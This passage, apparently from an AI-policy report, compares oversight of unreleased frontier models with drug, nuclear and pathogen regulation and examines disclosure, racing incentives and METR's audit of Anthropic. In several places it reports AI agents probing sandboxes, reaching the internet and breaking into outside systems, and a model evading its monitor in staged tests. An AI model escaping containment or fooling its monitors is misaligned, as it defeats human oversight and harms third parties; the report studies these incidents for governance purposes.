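But the agency is now inspecting less. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, with other reforms, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It kept the two resident inspectors. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plants will also run their own security drills while the NRC observes. The agency says 25 years of improving performance justify the lighter regime. One of its employees told CNN, in a report carried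 by KEYT, that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find". Both claims can be true, but frontier AI developers have no 25-year record that could justify lighter inspection.

### Pathogens: rules for the research itself

Of the three, pathogen research is the most similar to work on an unreleased model, because a laboratory can start an epidemic without selling a product. In the United States, the rules depend on which pathogens a laboratory holds, what research it plans to do and who funds that research.

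Institutions that take NIH money and work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have a biosafety committee. Under the current rules, as summarised by NIH (2026), these institutions have 30 days to report a significant accident or violation, but must immediately report any possible exposure to a pathogen in a laboratory at either of the two highest containment levels. The public can request these reports under freedom of information law, but cannot request AI incident reports in California this way. NIH has proposed extending the system to all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk work. It took comments on the draft until 19 October 2026 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

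A laboratory must register with the US health department before it can hold or use any of the most dangerous listed agents, such as the Ebola virus. Stix and colleagues explain that it must also submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and that the Attorney General must assess the security risk. These rules apply to private companies as well as universities. A comparable AI rule would require a certificate to keep the weights of a dangerous model, even if nobody was running it.

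The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on 20 July, covers experiments according to their likely results, because a list of pathogens can't include one that nobody has made yet. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society by changing a biological agent in one of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment.

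Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project is dangerous gain-of-function research or might become so. If it might become so, a panel of at least five experts at their institution weighs the risks and benefits and drafts a plan to keep the work within the rules. An independent body then reviews the plan and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Its job is to make sure that the project won't turn into the prohibited kind of research, which it can't approve.

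Experiments can still produce unexpected results, so a scientist whose work may have gone beyond what is allowed must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Each year, the review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no such concern. These audits can find risks that scientists haven't declared, while declared risks are reviewed anyway. Institutions can protect business secrets in their reports, and the review body must publish its recommendations each year without revealing sensitive details.

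These powers depend mostly on federal money. The United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties, and privately funded research mostly falls outside federal policy unless it involves a listed agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The July policy narrows the gap slightly by requiring institutions that take federal life-science money to tell their main funder each year about risky work that someone else pays for. A company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow the rules. With few exceptions, the ban also exempts computer work, so a scientist can use software to design a more dangerous virus as long as nobody proposes to make it.

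The government was also slow to write the policy. In May 2025 the White House promised new restrictions within a few months. By September the deadlines had passed, and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that NIH was still funding risky research on viruses. The policy appeared 14 months after the promise, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review panels. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, AI capability on METR's tasks would grow almost fifteenfold in 14 months.

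### How the rules for AI compare

The last column below covers a model that its developer uses only internally, under the laws described above for California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

| | New drug | Nuclear plant | Dangerous pathogen work | Unreleased frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First trial in people; later changes and serious reactions | Plan to build or run a reactor; then any event on a list | Holding a listed agent; applying for federal money; an accident or surprising result | The company's own risk assessments; a company-level filing in New York and Illinois from 2027; 10²⁵ training operations in Europe, if the Act applies |
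| Recipient | FDA, and researchers using the drug | NRC | Health department, funding agency and the institution's own reviewers | State agencies or the EU's AI Office |
| Shortest deadline after trouble | 7 days | 1 hour | Immediate for some exposures; 24 hours for prohibited gain-of-function results | 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; otherwise 2 to 15 days |
| Confidential | Often the application's existence; trade secrets | Security details, design secrets and the industry's assessments of plants | Business secrets and security information | Almost everything about internal use |
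| Who verifies | FDA staff and ethics committees | Resident and visiting inspectors | Institutional panels and a federal review body | Assessors whom the company admits; auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Who can stop the work | FDA | NRC | The scientist, who must stop; the funder, by withdrawing money; the health department, for listed agents | In practice, the developer |
| Documented failure | Fialuridine deaths, 1993 | Davis-Besse, 2002 | Policy 14 months in the making | The Hugging Face attack, which no reporting duty covered |

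The biggest difference is who can stop the work. The FDA, the NRC and the bodies that fund pathogen research all control something the applicant wants: permission to sell a drug, a licence to generate electricity or a grant. A drug company answers the FDA's questions because it can't make money from the drug without the FDA's approval. The rules also forbid it to drag out a trial once it has enough data to apply to sell the drug.

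A developer that keeps a model to itself isn't asking the government for anything, so the government needs another source of leverage. Stix and colleagues suggest that it could offer AI companies energy or better security in return for information about internal models. It could also require disclosure in its own contracts, much as the July policy uses grants to learn about privately funded experiments. A legislature could require disclosure by law, as several now have, but the penalty must be large enough to make companies comply.

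### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug has a defined use. Trial planners decide in advance what to measure, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks, and the FDA can judge the result against that. Nobody can list everything a model like Alder 5 might do, so a regulator can only test a sample of its abilities. The first human trials are a closer match to model testing than later ones, because the FDA is mainly checking whether the drug is safe, usually in 20 to 80 people. Unlike Hugging Face, those people have agreed to take part.

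A drug has no effect until someone takes it, so the FDA can let a company invent whatever compounds it likes and begin its oversight with the first human dose. A model has no such clear starting point, because it can act on other systems during training and someone can steal it as soon as its weights exist. The nearest equivalent is probably the moment when a developer lets it run code outside a closed test, but developers can misjudge when that happens. In July, OpenAI mistakenly thought its agents were in a closed test.

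Nuclear engineers know enough about how a reactor should behave to set limits for temperature and pressure and treat anything outside them as a warning. The NRC's rules also require an operator, during an event, to report plant behaviour "that is not understood". This rule suits a reactor but would not work for a frontier model, because developers don't fully understand how the model behaves even in normal use. They would either report everything or decide privately what to report.

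A reactor also stays in one place, where inspectors can examine it directly, and nobody can quickly copy it to another site. An inspector at an AI company would spend most of the day reading logs and would have to trust that they were complete.

Like a pathogen, an unreleased model is dangerous before it has any commercial use. A single accident with either can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and the scientists may not know what they have made until they have made it. Unlike a virus, a model can examine its surroundings to find a way out of the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did, and can help design the next model. But a virus is worse in that it needs only hosts to spread, whereas a thief who copies a frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware to run it at scale.

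Of the pathogen rules, the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research applies least well to AI. Biologists can do most of their work without making anything more dangerous, but frontier developers aim to make models more capable, and a model that can find security holes for defenders can also find them for attackers. Banning such gains would shut down the frontier AI industry. The ban is precaution in Marchant and Stevens's sense, but the duties to report surprises and submit to audits don't depend on it, so a gradualist could accept those duties and reject the ban.

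### Rules that AI regulators could borrow

The nuclear event list is the easiest thing to copy. It names events in advance, includes faults that hurt nobody and leaves little doubt about whether a report is due. For AI, the list might include an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox, someone using a stolen password to access model weights, and staff switching off a monitor outside a planned test. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get online in late May, so an eight-hour reporting deadline would have given a regulator more than a month's notice before the attack on Hugging Face.

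Someone would have to read all these reports. The 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October are manageable, but developers would file many more if they had to report every failed attempt to get past a monitor. The NRC limits the number of reports by not requiring one when a single component fails and a working back-up was available. An AI regulator could similarly ignore an escape attempt that the next barrier stopped, at least until such attempts became common.

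Under drug rules, a company running a trial must warn other researchers who use the same drug, so that they can protect their patients. If AI law worked this way, OpenAI would have had to warn Services Australia directly. It is harder to decide whom to warn about a danger that hasn't yet reached anyone, but a developer at least knows which outside systems its agents have interacted with.

Auditing denials would help with the judgements that AI law leaves to developers, such as whether a change to a model is "material". Suppose Alder makes eight significant changes to Alder 5 and wrongly describes each of them as minor. If a regulator checks a random quarter of such decisions, the chance that it looks at one or more of the eight is

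1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90.

A single false statement would have a 75 per cent chance of going undetected, but anyone who made them repeatedly would soon be caught. This calculation assumes that the regulator knows about every change, so the regulator would need a complete log from Alder and someone able to tell whether anything was missing.

Resident inspectors could help check the log. Two at each of half a dozen frontier developers would total 12 people, compared with the NRC's 150. Davis-Besse suggests that they would have to read the underlying records rather than rely on the company's summary.

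Stix and colleagues take another idea from the chemical industry. A manufacturer that wants to try out a new substance on a few customers must tell the US Environmental Protection Agency how much it will make and how many people it might expose, and can't exceed those figures. Stix and colleagues propose similar limits on who can use an internal model. But the number of copies of a model matters at least as much as the number of users, since one user can run many agents at once.

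### Delay, vague rules and the advantage of being big

Critics most often complain that these regimes are slow. Contested hearings on reactor licences often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a new rule that aims to finish most of them in about a year, partly by starting the hearing while NRC staff are still reviewing the application, without lowering the safety standard. This suggests that some of the delay came from holding the review and the hearing one after the other and had little to do with safety, which is encouraging for anyone designing an AI regulator.

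Even the faster schedule would be too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. A review body that took 90 days over the first model would still have been reviewing it when the second came out. Amodei warns that drug approval, which typically takes seven or eight years, will become backlogged when AI produces large numbers of new medicines. He still wants regulators to be able to block the release of AI models that fail safety tests, and proposes that the government could authorise private organisations to do the testing. Private testing might keep the queue short, but a power to block releases would not apply to unreleased models.

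The FDA's 30-day default is more promising, since work goes ahead unless the regulator objects in time. At the current doubling time, capability grows by about a fifth in 30 days. But a regulator with too few experts would let most work through.

Vague rules can do as much damage as slow ones. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, said the July policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), other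 experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. That would be a poor result for resilience, since the suspended work includes research on defences.

The suspensions came from a ban. A vague duty to report would have disrupted the scientists' work much less, because they could have filed an unnecessary form and carried on. This is a good reason for legislators who are unsure where the danger lies to require reports before they prohibit anything.

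In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan raise the broader objection that controls on AI would have to grow with each advance and then spread to the next powerful technology. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but nobody had to rebuild the system every few years. Their example concerns weapons, and the rules for power stations have been less dramatic. But they are right that licensing each new model would give officials a lasting say over what companies can build and publish, while a phone call reporting a failed sandbox would not.

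Regulation can also protect the companies that already dominate an industry. Existing reactor owners already have licences, while newcomers with unusual designs have to fit rules that regulators wrote for older designs. The NRC acknowledges that its regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies". Ball worries that outside checks on AI developers could also protect dominant companies.

The state AI laws use a $500 million revenue threshold to avoid this, but revenue is a poor test for unreleased models. A company that sells nothing, as Safe Superintelligence seems to intend for now, could stay below the threshold no matter how capable its models became. The rules for listed pathogens don't have this gap, because a laboratory must register before it can hold Ebola virus, regardless of its revenue.

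## Why do trade secrets, security and racing make disclosure hard?

A developer that describes an unreleased model may give its competitors useful information, whereas a laboratory that registers its Ebola virus gives its competitors almost none. The description could also help thieves, and rivals who learn that they are behind may cut corners to catch up. Rules that solve one of these problems can make another worse.

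### What a rival can learn

A developer can disclose that a capability exists, how well a model performs, or how it obtained the result. The table applies these three kinds of disclosure to Alder 5, the invented model from the specimen report.

| Disclosure | Example | Use to a rival | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Alder 5 is much better than Alder 4 at finding software flaws | Learns that the goal is within reach | Can start speeding up its patches |
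| Performance | It broke into 31 of 50 test programs, against 9 | Learns how far behind it is | Learns how urgent the work is and which programs are most at risk |
| Method | The training data and techniques behind the improvement | Can copy the result | Usually none |

The method behind a capability gain is the most valuable secret, but a hospital or a software maker can prepare for the new capability without knowing the method. Investigators sometimes need it, for instance to learn whether training rewarded a model for breaking out of its sandbox, but developers can share it with them confidentially.

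Developers can reply that disclosing information in one of these categories can reveal information in another. Researchers spend much of their time on ideas that don't work, so learning that a rival has succeeded is useful in itself. Competitors can also use detailed scores to guess how a model was trained, for example if it has improved greatly at code but not at all at biology. This is presumably why Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's public assessment.

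But companies announce hidden capabilities when it benefits them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their models' mathematical abilities. They can hardly argue, then, that the existence of a capability is too secret to disclose to a regulator.

The state laws protect trade secrets by letting developers black out parts of the documents they have to publish. In New York, developers can do this to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

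Information about internal use gets much stronger protection. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and substituted confidential summaries. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that New York also exempts these summaries from public-records requests. New York officials may consider trade secrets before passing reports on.

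Some lawyers still think disclosure puts developers at risk. Martinez (2025) points out that California's right to redact covers only published documents, and that developers often hold other companies' proprietary information under non-disclosure agreements. These agreements could cause trouble if the state wanted raw technical files. But a summary of the developer's own risk assessment should seldom need a supplier's secrets, and many such agreements already allow disclosures that the law requires. If anything, the states have protected too much, because keeping the whole summary confidential hides the fact that Alder 5 can break into software, when blacking out a few lines would be enough to hide Alder's methods.

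### A guide for thieves

Reporting removes some of the protection against theft that METR saw in secrecy. A foreign intelligence service would learn from Alder's full report which model was worth stealing, that 140 employees could use it, and that it had evaded its monitor in 6 of 200 staged attempts. A regulator would hold similar reports on every large developer, so spies could get them all with one break-in.

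In January 2024, intruders got into an online system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The agency found no evidence that they had copied any of these documents. An archive of AI reports would need even better protection, because some of the models it described might be able to break into it, much as an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal without anyone telling it to.

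A thief who reads the report still doesn't have the model's weights, however, because those stay with the developer. Intelligence services also don't need a state archive to identify OpenAI and Anthropic as targets. Most of the added danger comes from a few details, such as who has access and how the safeguards fail. An inspector could read these at the developer's offices and file only a conclusion. Stix and colleagues would similarly limit sensitive information about internal models to selected readers, including cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

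Secrecy can also let bad security continue. Outsiders can't press Alder to fix the problem if they don't know about the stolen password. The case for silence is strongest when a model can exploit a flaw that software makers haven't yet repaired. Even then, the software makers need to know, so it is sensible to tell them first and everyone else after the repair.

### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

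The racing objection applies even if nobody steals or copies anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.

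The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means ability matters more than taking risks.

Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both teams know this. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0. The other team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20 per cent chance of success. It would do so, because losing would give it nothing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead. Its rival would then have to abandon all precautions just to draw level, which would gain it nothing, so the leader wins with a 70 per cent chance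 of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice in this example is a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75. If the teams don't know their own capabilities either, lowering safety by one percentage point raises both a team's chance of winning and the risk of disaster by half a point. Neither team gains by reducing safety, so both choose total safety.

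| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race (1.5 and 1.2) | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| Uneven race (1.8 and 0.4) | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Developers already test their own models, so the safety in the first column is lost with or without a disclosure rule. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that teams were ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. By 2026 the realistic choice is between the other two columns, in which teams know either only their own capabilities or their rivals' as well. On average, openness raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent, but it removes the risk when one team is far ahead.

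Even that order depends on the values of *e* and *µ*. If both are 0.5, so that the teams are less hostile but gain more from taking risks, the risk is 67 per cent when each team knows every team's capability and 78 per cent when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

### What later models change

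In the original model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. They added a parameter *m* for how decisive a lead is. If the difference between the two scores is *d*, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the leader wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 per cent if *m* is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

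A small lead doesn't yet seem to settle the competition between AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other, and both have plenty of customers. Recursive self-improvement could change this by letting a company with a small lead pull away for good. Openness would then be most dangerous in the same circumstances in which people worry most about secrecy.

Armstrong's teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when capability gets ahead of safety research, and each company would like the other to slow down. If the danger is low, they race no matter how much they can see of each other's progress. If it is high enough, they can both hold back even when internal models stay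 hidden for a long time. At intermediate levels of danger, they keep holding back only if each can find out soon enough that the other has sped up.

The longest documented wait for a model in 2026 was three and a half months. In that time, a company that secretly kept developing AI could become about twice as capable as a rival that had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies might still race however short the delay in disclosure, because a company that expects its rival to race has little reason to slow down alone.

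Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less favourable to transparency. It studies companies that cannot resume once they stop. When a company learns very slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. But if the companies trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can also do harm, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection must become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

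People who learn that they are behind may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They were playing a simplified game and had no company to protect, but the result is a reason not to publish a quarterly ranking of unreleased models.

Disclosure wouldn't stop all racing, because some of its causes have little to do with information. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, calculate that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off.

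### Worst-case guesses, in America and China

When companies don't disclose their capabilities, their rivals have to guess at them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its opponent may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. They give the example of Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

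An American official who sees a Chinese open-weight model a few months behind the frontier can't rule out that its developer has a much better one in private. A Chinese official has more reason to suspect the same of American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they have better models than the ones they release. Each official may then advise their government to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one side racing makes the other more likely to race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing promotes secrecy. Both officials will therefore have even less information the next time they have to guess what the other country's developers have.

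This is a good argument for exchanging information but a weaker one for publishing it unilaterally, because California can't make a laboratory in Beijing file a report. Accurate information also doesn't always calm a rivalry, since a government that learned it was far behind might race harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. Governments that see each other as mortal enemies can't count on that restraint.

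*The IAEA Solution* suggests a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A government that has already published what it knows has less to offer. Disclosure is easier to secure among companies in one country, because a legislature can require all of them to report.

### Reasons to boast

Developers that need money may say too much about their unreleased models, rather than too little. Investors can't try these models, so they have to judge their promise by what the company and its employees say. The sums involved can be large. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

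Warnings can serve as advertisements too. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within two weeks in June both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. They may have been sincere, but a company would also call its model dangerously powerful to convince investors that it was winning. The anonymous claims about internal models that Mills reported appeared five days after Anthropic's listing. The timing doesn't make them false, and many of her sources were alarmed rather than boastful, but employees who own shares have a financial interest in being believed.

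Companies sometimes face pressure to understate danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement at the centre of its business plan while playing down the danger. A company might plausibly stress capability to investors while stressing ordinary risk management to regulators.

False claims could make the race itself more dangerous. In the uneven race above, the leader has a capability of 1.8 and its rival 0.4, so the leader can take full safety precautions and still stay ahead. If the rival falsely claimed a capability of 1.5 and the leader believed it, the leader would think its lead was only 0.3 and cut its safety to that level, raising the risk of disaster from zero to 70 per cent. Accurate reports therefore compete with rumours and sales talk, which the comparison between openness and secrecy leaves out.

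The law already discourages some exaggeration by developers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, is a filing under the Securities Act of 1933, which allows investors to sue over important false statements. But a hope that a model will soon improve itself is harder to prove false than a sales figure. Regulators could limit such exaggeration by comparing what a developer tells them with what it tells investors and asking it to explain any difference.

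### Cheaper ways to disclose

Most of these drawbacks depend on who gets the information and when. Alder's report already has one version for the public and another for the regulator. A third, for the makers of vulnerable programs, could list the kinds of attack that worked. Details of Alder's training methods and the weaknesses in its monitoring could stay on its premises, where inspectors could examine them. Competitors would learn something from the public version, but much less than from the full report.

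Tiered access requires outsiders to trust the people in the inner tiers. Publishing the scores later would reduce this problem. If the regulator released them after six months, frontier capability would have grown about 3.2-fold by then, so rivals would gain little from them. Historians and critics could still check whether the regulator had missed an obvious warning. The delay should run from the date the developer files the report, because otherwise a company that never releases its model could keep the report secret forever. New York's five-year rule for redacted text shows that developers can preserve the full record, though the law sets no date for making it public.

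A six-month delay would be too long for companies trying to hold one another to an agreement, but they don't need the scores to do this. A regulator that received every report promptly could announce whether all the companies had kept to an agreed limit, without revealing which was ahead.

Regulators could also publish industry-wide figures. These protect individual companies only if they cover enough of them, because with two companies each can subtract its own number and work out the other's. Averages can also hide a problem at a single developer. If experts review 90 per cent of training changes at five companies and 30 per cent at the sixth, the average is 80 per cent. It would be more useful to publish that one company in six had fallen below half, so that legislators would learn of the problem without the company being named.

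Simultaneous reporting addresses a different problem, which is that a developer that volunteers information alone helps its competitors and gets nothing back. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes a test that rules should not systematically put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. A common filing date would meet the part of that test about laboratories, though it would not cover foreign developers.

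Simultaneous disclosure might also end the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. In the illustrative scenario, this takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. In the model, if each laboratory published its capability findings at once, all three would slow to the coordinated pace on their own, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added.

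However, laboratories can achieve that result only by sharing the research itself, which is the secret they value most. If they reported only test scores, they would have as much to gain from speed as before. Gan makes the same criticism of the safety audits in the White House accord, and acknowledges that, in practice, publication comes late, leaves some research private and reaches foreign rivals.

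A common date would still make the reports easier to compare, because the state laws let developers file on different schedules. If two equally advanced companies tested their models three months apart, the company that tested later would seem about 1.8 times as capable because of the date alone.

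## How can outsiders check claims about a model they cannot use?

Developers can file inaccurate reports even when they all file on the same day. A developer may understate its capabilities, perhaps to avoid regulation or keep its rivals calm, or overstate them to impress investors.

Suppose Alder, the invented company from the specimen report, says that its unreleased model can find unknown flaws in a popular web browser. Finding one real flaw with the model is enough to confirm the claim. If Alder instead says that none of its models can do this, no single test can confirm it, because Alder may have another model or the testers may not have tried hard enough. One counterexample would refute the claim, but somebody has to find it. Outsiders can therefore expose overstatement fairly easily if they can insist on a demonstration, but they may miss understatement even after a lot of checking.

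The difference between the public and private versions of a report can also be quite mild. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up that AI gave its research at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below double, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But that wording ruled out a possibility the private version had left open, and only someone who had read both could tell.

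METR had read both. By its calculation, the private figures for one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up, and it thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, which is a little over half a year of one person's time.

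METR saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, measurements from training runs, and figures on computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. It also saw forecasts for a future model and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

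Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per month since October 2025) / (points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025).

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
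| 95 per cent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Most of the other analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects the uncertainty in the benchmark results. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

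The overall judgement also drew on evidence that METR couldn't publish. Most of the team agreed with it, but not everyone did.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. Scores from unreleased internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. People who watched only products could therefore have missed a change in the trend, although a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the change look bigger than it was.

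METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace.

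The 80 per cent figure is a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff did not agree on it, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more of them.

In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. A company that published only the poll would have greatly overstated its progress.

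Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined how much an outsider could learn from Anthropic's announcement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and the estimate falls if AI takes more lines to do the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

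METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

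### What readers can and cannot conclude

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of its forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but defended the cuts on commercial grounds.

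Publishing the hidden evidence would still have left some questions open. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

Readers can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before on tasks with clear answers, and that AI is probably a large part of the reason. They can't reproduce METR's overall judgement, check the 80 per cent figure or tell which stages of training have sped up. They also can't learn how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

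Anthropic may have had a reason to overstate its progress. METR published its findings on 5 November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares, and news of rapid improvement may have appealed to investors. Anthropic had also supplied the scores. But its public statement in August had leaned towards caution, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the findings.

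Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. If legislators kept it secret, a subpoena would let them see the evidence without giving it to rivals.

In September, before METR finished, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) questioned the emphasis on verification. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. It would also be harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

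She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had come close to this ideal, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The same was not true of the Anthropic assessment, probably because of its subject. Describing how agents misbehaved gives competitors little help, but explaining why research has sped up may show them how to speed up their own. Evidence about the pace of unreleased progress is therefore the hardest to publish, and outsiders have the fewest other sources on it.

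### Evaluators with a desk at the company

A visiting assessor sees what the company has prepared and then leaves. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. An embedded evaluator would still be at the company and could check the patches.

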